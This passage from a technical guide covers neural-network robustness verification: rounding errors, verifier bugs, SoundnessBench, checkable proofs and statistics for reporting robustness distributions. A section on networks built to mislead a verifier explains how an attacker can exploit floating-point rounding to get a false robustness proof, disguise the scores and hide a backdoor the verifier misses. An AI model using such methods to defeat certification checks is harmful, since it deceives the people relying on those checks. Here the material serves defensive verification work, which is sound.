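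These images are atypical because step 1 brings the smallest margin almost to zero. A very fine search for ε* also does this, so the last digits of its lower bound are unreliable. On an ordinary network, the effect on ε* is tiny. If rounding changes the margin by 10⁻⁶ and the margin falls by 6 per unit of distance, as in the toy network, the threshold moves by less than 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a step on the MNIST grid.

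Looser proofs have some protection against rounding errors. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Its relaxation usually leaves a margin that can absorb a small rounding error.

Solvers for mixed-integer programs also accept small violations of their constraints. In the ReLU encoding from the section on complete verification, the constraint y ≤ u·a keeps a unit's output y at zero when its binary variable a is 0. A typical solver treats a = 0.00001 as zero. If the upper bound u is 1,000, the unit can output 0.01 when it should be off. Such tolerances mostly produce false adversarial examples, which can be detected by running the real network on them. Tight bounds on each unit reduce the problem by making u smaller.

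### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Rounding matters much more if someone designs a network to exploit it. In double precision, numbers just above 2⁵⁴ are 4 apart, so adding 1 to 2⁵⁴ changes nothing. The sum (2⁵⁴ + 1) − 2⁵⁴ therefore gives 0, whereas (2⁵⁴ − 2⁵⁴) + 1 gives 1. If the predicted class depends on such a sum, a verifier that adds the terms in a different order from the network can compute a different class.

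Zombori and colleagues showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) that rounding errors can make a network's actual robustness very different from the value a complete verifier computes. They also hid a backdoor in a network, and the verifier missed it. Adding a very small perturbation to the weights defeats their attack, but they expected other attacks to be possible.

Jia and Rinard built a network without any huge weights for which CROWN gives a wrong result. The first class's score is the output of a single final ReLU, and the second class's score is always 10⁻⁷. They set the final ReLU's bias as high as possible while keeping the unit off throughout the box, so in exact arithmetic the second class always scores higher. All the earlier ReLUs are always on, so a verifier can merge their layers by multiplying the weight matrices, but the network applies them one at a time.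 The two calculations round differently, and at some inputs the network's final ReLU outputs more than 10⁻⁷, so the first class scores higher. Jia and Rinard found such inputs for all five ways of computing convolutions.

A winning score of 10⁻⁷ would look suspicious, but an attacker can make the scores look ordinary by multiplying them by 10⁷ and limiting them to between −2 and 2. The attacker can also spread the multiplication over several layers so that no single weight stands out.

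This is mainly a risk for people who verify networks from an untrusted source. Proving robustness at 0.1 and then claiming only 0.09999 does not reliably protect them, because a network can be designed to have a much larger discrepancy. A sound alternative is to widen every intermediate bound by at least the largest error the deployed software could make, which makes the proof specific to that software. Another is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps coarse enough that rounding removes all numerical error. Using exact arithmetic only in the verifier would not be enough, because the deployed network would still round.

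### Conversion errors and bugs

Most verifiers read the network from an ONNX file and the query from a VNN-LIB file. Exporting a network can change it, for example by omitting the normalisation step. A simple check is to run a few hundred inputs, including perturbed ones, through both the original and exported networks. Score differences of around 10⁻⁶ are normal, but a difference of 0.01 usually points to a conversion error.

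Query files can also be a source of error. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted subtly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with parsers for several programming languages.

It also helps to test the verifier on queries with known answers. An attack already provides these, since every query with a radius above a confirmed attack bound has an adversarial example. If the verifier reports a proof of robustness for one of them, there is an error in the verifier, the converted network or the query file.

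#### Adversarial examples hidden on purpose

Ordinary attacks find only easy test cases, and most verifiers solve those by running their own attack before they compute any bounds. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to have adversarial examples that attacks miss. They placed each one close to a corner of the box by changing every input value by 98% to 100% of ε.

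Zhou and colleagues trained the network to misclassify the planted points by only a small margin, because a large margin would make them easier to find, and to resist PGD everywhere else in the box. They trained on the perturbations that PGD had found in the last 300 rounds, not just the latest one. When they used only the latest, no planted example stayed hidden.

They then discarded every planted example if PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or AutoAttack found an adversarial example in its box. This left 206 examples on 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs. They measured the planted points' distance from the decision boundary on two networks, where it averaged less than 0.001. The benchmark also contains 260 ordinary queries, so developers can't assume that every query has an adversarial example.

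| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh activations, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none (does not support the transformers) |
| PyRAT | 0 | none (does not support the transformers) |

The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for splitting on activations. Both verifiers gave fewer false proofs when they split the input box. Both relied on the auto_LiRPA library, which assumed that the windows in an average-pooling layer never overlap or leave gaps. When windows did overlap or leave gaps, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have fixed the bug, and both verifiers now use the corrected version. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

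Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. None of the verifiers gave a false proof on the plain ReLU networks without pooling, so proofs for other kinds of network probably need the most care.

Passing the benchmark is also weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues put deliberate bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of the networks. When the bug made the verifiers discard random subproblems, they gave no false proofs until they discarded 38% to 45% of them. When the bug shrank the box and the intermediate bounds, the first false proof appeared at a reduction of 26% to 50%, although shrinking the box by 3% already excludes the planted example. The likely reason is that these networks are hard to verify, so a verifier with a milder bug runs out of time before it can give a false proof.

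Kaulen and colleagues report that every query in the 2025 competition's version of the benchmark had an adversarial example. The 2026 version included queries with and without adversarial examples. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 45 of its 60 queries and proved 14 robust. It received one penalty on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT received eight. Across the main track, NeuralSAT had 94 penalties, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. A penalty does not necessarily mean a false proof, because the competition also penalises missing or invalid adversarial examples.

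### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record its reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it. For the toy network at ε = 0.25, the record would list the two cases from the first section and a multiplier for each. With the ReLU on, the margin is 1.8 + 6x, and multiplying x ≥ −0.25 by 6 shows that the margin is at least 0.3. With the ReLU off, the multiplier is −2.

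The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole box and that the multipliers 6 and −2 give positive margins. It doesn't search, so it can be short and use exact fractions.

Isac and colleagues added proofs of this kind to Marabou in 2022. Zhou and colleagues object that such proofs are tied to one verifier and can't be used to test others. Later work has started to remove this limit. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer proposed a common proof format that records the tree of on/off choices, and a program that checks proofs in this format. Some verifiers replace the network with a simplified one, and for these Elboher and colleagues (2025) also prove that the simplification is valid.

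The competition does not yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues describe doing so as a longer-term goal. Proof size is one obstacle, because a proof needs an entry for every final subproblem and a hard query can have hundreds of thousands of them. Checking a proof does not catch mistakes in the converted network or the query file, and if the proof assumes exact arithmetic, it does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

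### When an adversarial example contradicts a proof

If a verifier has proved robustness up to 0.045 and an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.043, one of the two results is wrong. (A time-out never causes such a contradiction, because it only leaves the gap wider.) Comparing the two bounds for every input takes almost no computation, and the following steps usually settle which one is wrong:

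1. Confirm that both results concern the same original image, class, norm, pixel limits and version of the network.
2. Recompute the distance in double precision. The closest single-precision number to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so a point can be inside the box in one format and outside it in the other.
3. Run the input through both the deployed network and the file that the verifier read. If only one of them changes class, the conversion or rounding is to blame.
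4. Look at the margin. On an ordinary network, a margin of −0.5 is far too large to be a rounding error, so the proof is wrong. A margin of −10⁻⁶ could be either.
5. If the proof is wrong, compare the input to each ReLU at the adversarial point with the bounds that the verifier computed before splitting. The first layer with a value outside its bounds probably contains the bug. If all values are inside, the error came later.

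ACT, a verifier in the 2026 competition, automates a check similar to step 5 by comparing sampled runs of the network with the bounds ACT computed. If the cause is still unclear, a tool called DelBugV can shrink the network to a small example that still triggers the bug.

Earlier editions of the competition allowed counterexamples to violate the input limits slightly, so a proof and a counterexample could both be correct. In the toy network, for example, a proof at ε = 0.2999 is correct, but a tolerance of 0.0002 would also admit x = −0.30005, where the margin is negative. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample overrules any proof. If the output misses them by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns full points but can't be used to penalise another tool's proof.

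The same comparison identified CLEVER scores that were too high to be lower bounds. Comparing only the averages can miss such errors. For the adversarially trained network under the l₂ norm, Siedel and colleagues found that 14% of the scores exceeded the attack distance, although the mean attack distance was more than four times the mean score.

A false proof can go undetected when the attack bound is loose. On the toy network, where ε* is 0.3, a false lower bound of 0.45 does not contradict an attack bound of 0.5. Tightening the attack bound to 0.35 exposes the error, so it is worth running the strongest available attacks before relying on an unusually high lower bound. If a proof turns out to be false, every other proof from the same verifier version on the same type of layer needs rechecking.

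## Reporting results for a set of inputs

A study of a whole test set gives a lower and an upper bound on ε* for each input. These bounds form two curves that enclose the robustness distribution, which is the distribution of ε* over the set.

### The two enclosing curves

The cumulative distribution of ε* gives the share of inputs whose ε* is below any chosen ε, and robust accuracy at ε is the remaining share. An input whose lower bound is at least ε is certainly robust at ε, and an input whose upper bound is ε or less certainly isn't. Therefore

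share of inputs with lower bound ≥ ε ≤ robust accuracy at ε ≤ share of inputs with upper bound > ε.

Take five correctly classified inputs on the MNIST grid. Time-outs have left a wide gap for input 4.

| Input | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

At ε = 0.040, only input 5 is proven robust, so the lower bounds give a robust accuracy of 20%. The closest known adversarial example for input 4 is at 0.061, so input 4 might also be robust at ε = 0.040, and the upper bounds give 40%.

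| ε | Robust accuracy from lower bounds | From upper bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.020 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.030 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.040 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.065 | 20% | 20% |

The curves coincide at perturbation sizes where no input is undecided, such as 0.065. They differ at 0.012 because of the grid step around input 1, and at the next three sizes because of input 4.

The area between the curves equals the average gap between the bounds, which is 0.0108 here, and input 4 accounts for 85% of it. The mean ε* is between 0.0302 and 0.0410, and the median is between 0.023 and 0.033. Bosman and colleagues shade the area between the curves in their graphs, so readers can see where the results are imprecise.

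### Unresolved and misclassified inputs

Leaving out input 4 would make the results look exact. Robust accuracy at 0.040 would be 25% (one of four inputs), although the true value for all five inputs can only be 20% or 40%. In a larger set, leaving out such inputs also biases the result, because verifiers tend to fail on some kinds of input more than others.

The share of unresolved inputs can be large. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, Bosman and colleagues got no answer to any query for 29 of the 47 correctly classified test images. The mean lower bound of 0.006 and the average gap of 0.023 cover only the other 18. They excluded this network from further analysis and decided not to add images selected because the verifier could handle them, since that would favour easy images.

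An input without any answers still has an interval, from 0 with no upper end. On this network, such intervals alone leave robust accuracy uncertain by 62 percentage points at every ε. Faster methods can narrow them. A PGD attack at 8/255 (about 0.031) reduced the network's accuracy on the test set from 51.0% to 26.4%, so about half of the correctly classified images have an upper bound no larger than that. An incomplete verifier could raise some of the lower bounds.

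Intervals also work when fitting a distribution to the results. Kielhöfer (2024), in *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, uses the likelihood

L(θ) = ∏ᵢ [F(uᵢ; θ) − F(ℓᵢ; θ)],

where ℓᵢ and uᵢ are the bounds for input i and F is the cumulative distribution with parameters θ. Input 4 contributes the factor F(0.061) − F(0.015), which says little about θ but doesn't distort the fit. An input without an upper bound contributes 1 − F(ℓᵢ).

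A report should also state how it treats misclassified inputs. Bosman, Münz and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, point out that such an input effectively has an ε* of 0 and should be counted in robust accuracy. At ε = 0.012, they report robust accuracies of 94.8% for the MNIST network mnist-net and 93.9% for another, relu_4_1024. The second figure can't include misclassified images, because relu_4_1024 classified only 92.9% of the training images and 93.5% of the test images correctly. If the figures are for test images, counting all 1,000 images, including the misclassified ones, lowers them to 92.4% and 87.8% and widens the difference between the networks from 0.9 to 4.6 percentage points.

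### Distributions on real networks

Bosman and colleagues built distributions from the lower bounds of up to 100 training and 100 test images per network. The values for 11 of the 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks were compatible with a log-normal distribution. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest a link to the gradients of such networks, which are also close to log-normal.

J. Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that ε* seemed to follow a normal distribution for some MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. According to Bosman and colleagues, that study approximated ε* with an incomplete verifier, so its values can fall short of ε* by a different factor on each image. This can change the shape of the distribution, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. But a normal distribution can't be exactly right, because it allows negative values. For the least robust of the 12 networks,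 with a mean of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.022, it would put about 9% of the images below zero.

**Training and test images.** It is safer to assess a network on test images than on training images. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two for any of the 12 networks, but this does not justify their conclusion that the distribution on a training set is enough. The mean lower bound was smaller on the test images for ten of the networks and equal for the other two. That could be chance, since all the networks share the same test images, which may just be slightly harder. However, with about 1,000 images per set, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found a significant difference for mnist-net, one of the three networks they studied. When they compared the sets digit by digit, at least seven of the 30 comparisons were significant, and chance would produce one or two.

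**Correlation between networks.** An image that is hard to break on one network tends to be hard to break on others. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the images have the same order on both networks and 0 if the orders are unrelated, averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. It was highest for similar architectures, reaching 0.82, and lowest for mnist-net and relu_4_1024, at 0.18 on training images and 0.13 on test images. A list of the images that are fragile on one network can therefore be nearly useless for predicting which are fragile on another.

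Bosman and colleagues found that the smallest perturbation sizes for most adversarially trained networks did not fit a log-normal distribution. The evidence is strong on MNIST, where the test rejected the log-normal on the test images for seven of the eight adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, most of these networks passed wherever the test was valid, but four that passed had results for only 17 to 25 images, which is too few to detect much deviation from a log-normal.

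Adversarial training may not be the only cause, because two conventionally trained convolutional MNIST networks also failed the test. On both, more than three-quarters of the test images had an unresolved query between their bounds, so the shape of the lower-bound curve partly reflects the perturbation sizes at which the verifier failed to resolve queries.

### What a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can show

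These findings rest on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical distance D between two cumulative curves. When comparing n values with a fixed distribution at the usual 5% significance level, the test rejects the distribution if D exceeds about 1.36/√n. For 100 images the limit is 0.136, so a network can pass even if its measured robust accuracy at some ε differs by 13 percentage points from the log-normal prediction. Passing means that the data are compatible with a log-normal, but they may also be compatible with several other distributions.

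The limit of 0.136 also assumes that the parameters of the log-normal were known in advance. If they were estimated from the same 100 images, the fitted curve lies closer to the data, and the correct limit is about 0.09.

A single rejection among 12 networks isn't strong evidence against log-normality either. If all 12 distributions were exactly log-normal and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one rejection.

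For five networks, Bosman and colleagues measured another 400 images. The curves looked much the same, but the test now rejected the log-normal. They attribute this to the test being "overly conservative" for large samples. A better explanation is that the test becomes more sensitive as the sample grows, since the limit for 400 values is only 0.068. The log-normal is then a useful approximation, but the test can detect its difference from the real distribution in larger samples.

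The grid may also be partly responsible, because the test assumes continuous values and the recorded lower bounds are all grid values. For the least robust network, a log-normal with the measured mean and standard deviation puts up to 6% of the images in a single grid step of 0.002. Rounding down to the grid can therefore shift the curve by almost the whole 0.068.

The comparison of training and test images is even less sensitive. With just under 100 images in each set, two curves must differ by about 20 percentage points for the test to detect it. With 1,000 in each, about 6 points are enough.

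### The robustness margin

Robust accuracy starts with a perturbation size and gives a share of inputs. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, propose the reverse. Their robustness margin is the size ε_σ for which

P(ε* < ε_σ) = σ,

with σ typically 0.05. A margin of 0.012 then means that 95% of correctly classified inputs withstand every perturbation up to 0.012. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, which is often easier than choosing an acceptable perturbation size.

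The margin is a quantile of the robustness distribution, so one can compute a confidence interval for it without assuming anything about the distribution's shape. With 100 inputs and σ = 0.05, the 95% interval runs from the second-smallest ε* to the 11th-smallest. To include the verifier's uncertainty, one can use the second-smallest lower bound on ε* and the 11th-smallest upper bound as the endpoints.

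The published formula for the 95% interval is unreliable for small samples because it uses the smallest sampled value as the lower end. With 20 inputs, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that every sampled value is above the true margin, so the interval contains the true margin only 63% of the time. With fewer than 72 inputs, the lower end should be 0.

Kielhöfer and colleagues also tested an interval that assumes a log-normal distribution. They drew repeated samples from about 1,000 measured values for each of three MNIST networks. The log-normal method needed about 100 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, while the other method needed at least 200. The MNIST search experiments averaged 2.8 CPU-hours per image, so using 100 fewer images would save about 280 CPU-hours per network.

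The saving depends on an assumption that Kielhöfer had earlier called "overly restrictive" after testing it on the same three networks. Kielhöfer estimated the 5% margin 100 times per network, using about 30 images each time, and compared each interval with a reference interval from about 1,000 images. The two intervals overlapped in 95, 81 and 86 of the 100 runs for the three networks. Some estimates were far enough off to rank the networks wrongly. For the most robust network, one estimate was 0.004 to 0.010, while the reference interval was 0.017 to 0.025.

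The algorithm may be partly responsible. It stopped adding images when the computed probability reached zero everywhere, but a log-normal distribution gives every interval a positive probability, so the zeros must be numerical errors. The later paper reports that its log-normal intervals were accurate, but it used a weaker check than before, testing only whether the range covered by 1,000 intervals included the reference value.

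Even the ranking of the networks differs between the two publications. In the earlier one, net_256x4 has the largest margin of the three, while the text of the later one describes it as the least robust. The interval without the log-normal assumption requires more images, but it is worth using for an important decision.

The margin also depends heavily on the rule for misclassified inputs. Kielhöfer's reference interval for relu_4_1024 is 0.007 to 0.015, but if misclassified inputs count as ε* = 0, the network's margin is exactly 0, because it misclassifies 5.9% of the test images.

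### Differences between classes

A single curve for the whole set can hide large differences between classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured ε* for 100 training and 100 test images of each digit. On relu_4_1024, 36 of the 45 pairs of digits had significantly different distributions, when about two would be expected by chance. One network can also be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different digit.

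They therefore recommend looking at robust recall, which is robust accuracy within one class. They also measured how much a 9 has to change before a network mistakes it for each of the other digits, and this distance varied by digit. Such differences matter when some mistakes are worse than others, as when mistaking a 130 km/h sign for a stop sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a 120 km/h sign.

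### Guarantees for inputs outside the sample

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, use a sample to make a statement about new inputs from the same source:

1. Draw a large random sample. For each input, record the network's confidence in its prediction and a robustness value from a local test, which can be an attack or a verifier.
2. For each confidence level κ, let M(κ) be the smallest robustness value among the sampled inputs with a confidence of at least κ.
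3. Use M(κ) as the bound for new inputs with a confidence of at least κ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of such inputs whose robustness value is below M(κ) is less than τ/p. The user chooses δ, τ and p. The guarantee applies to confidence levels that at least a fraction p of all inputs reach.

If a share τ of all inputs had confidence above one fixed threshold and robustness below another, a random sample of n inputs would miss all of them with probability at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. For τ = 0.0001, about 46,000 inputs are enough to keep this probability below δ = 0.01. Covering all pairs of thresholds at once takes 989,534 inputs, regardless of the size of the images or the network.

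Blohm and colleagues used that sample size with PGD, for a failure rate below 1%. With auto_LiRPA, an incomplete verifier, they used 31,635 inputs, for a failure rate below 5%. At 2.8 CPU-hours per input, a complete verifier would need about ten years of processor time for those 31,635 inputs.

Robustness values from a verifier are lower bounds on ε*, so the guarantee also holds for ε* itself. Values from an attack such as PGD are upper bounds, so the guarantee is only that the attack will rarely find an adversarial example closer than M(κ). There may be closer ones that it misses. A larger sample reduces the sampling error but not the attack's error.

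In tests on new images, 211 of 230 runs were consistent with the guarantee. These tests used the same attack or verifier as the original sample, so they could not show whether PGD had missed closer adversarial examples.

The guarantee is also sensitive to how the sample was drawn. If the sampling distribution differs from the real one by a total variation distance Λ (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the failure rate rises from τ/p to (τ + Λ)/(p − Λ). With the PGD settings, Λ = 0.001 raises it from 1% to 12%, and Λ = 0.005 raises it above 100%, which makes the guarantee meaningless. Blohm and colleagues created their samples by adding random noise to held-out images, so Λ is unknown and could be much larger than these values.

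### Ranking two networks

Attack bounds rank two networks correctly if they overestimate ε* by a similar factor on both. Suppose the true means are a and b, with a smaller than b, and the attack overestimates them by fractions x_a and x_b. The order reverses only if

(1 + x_a)/(1 + x_b) > b/a.

The mean excess in UG100 ranges from 0.3% to 8.8%. With excesses in this range, the estimated means would keep the order of the true means if the true means differ by more than about 8.5%, even when the smaller mean has the largest excess and the larger mean has the smallest. This range is for a strong pool of attacks on small networks, and only for images with a proved minimum.

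A training method that hinders attacks, for example by masking gradients, can make an attack overestimate ε* by much more on one network than on another. If network A has a mean ε* of 0.040 and network B has a mean of 0.050, but the attack overestimates these means by 50% and 5%, its mean upper bounds are 0.060 for A and 0.0525 for B, and A wrongly appears more robust.

Scholten found a similar problem with TabPFN, a classifier for tables of data, even though nobody had trained it to resist attacks. On a breast cancer dataset, TabPFN looked much more robust than logistic regression and support vector machines when FGSM and PGD attacked each model directly. But adversarial examples made for those simpler models fooled TabPFN almost every time. The pattern was similar on a spam dataset and weaker or mixed on others. When comparing models, it is therefore worth testing every adversarial example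 found for one model on all the others.

Lower bounds can also mislead when one network is harder to verify than another. Bosman and colleagues compared two versions of a convolutional MNIST network, one trained conventionally and one trained on adversarial examples of size up to 0.1.

| Training | Mean lower bound | Average gap | Mean upper bound (approximate) | Accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
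| Conventional | 0.127 | 0.016 | 0.143 | 10.8% |
| Adversarial | 0.133 | 0.053 | 0.186 | 40.6% |

Comparing the lower bounds gives an improvement of 5%, and comparing the upper bounds gives 30%. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that adversarial training raised the mean, although the PGD results make an improvement likely. To prove that one network has the larger mean, its lower bound must exceed the other's upper bound.

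Which network is more robust can also depend on ε. On about 1,000 images, mnist-net and relu_4_1024 had almost equal robust accuracy at ε = 0.012, but at ε = 0.04 mnist-net had 40.4% and relu_4_1024 had 71.9%. On the first 100 training images, mnist-net had led by 100% to 93% at ε = 0.012, so most of that lead came from the small sample.

### What to report

A study of a set of inputs should state:

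- the network and its accuracy on unperturbed inputs, the norm, the scale and limits of the input values, and any target class
- how it selected the inputs, how many there are in each class, and whether misclassified ones count as ε* = 0
- the grid, the time limit per query, the hardware and the total running time
- the attacks with their settings, and the verifier with its version number
- both bounds for every input, with the method behind each, and the adversarial examples themselves
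- how many inputs have an unresolved query between their bounds, and how many have no lower or no upper bound
- both cumulative curves, and robust accuracy as a range at each ε of interest
- a confidence interval for every mean or margin
- for every statistical test, the number of inputs, the number of tests, and whether the parameters came from the same data
- which conclusions rest on proofs and which rest on an attack's failure to find anything closer.
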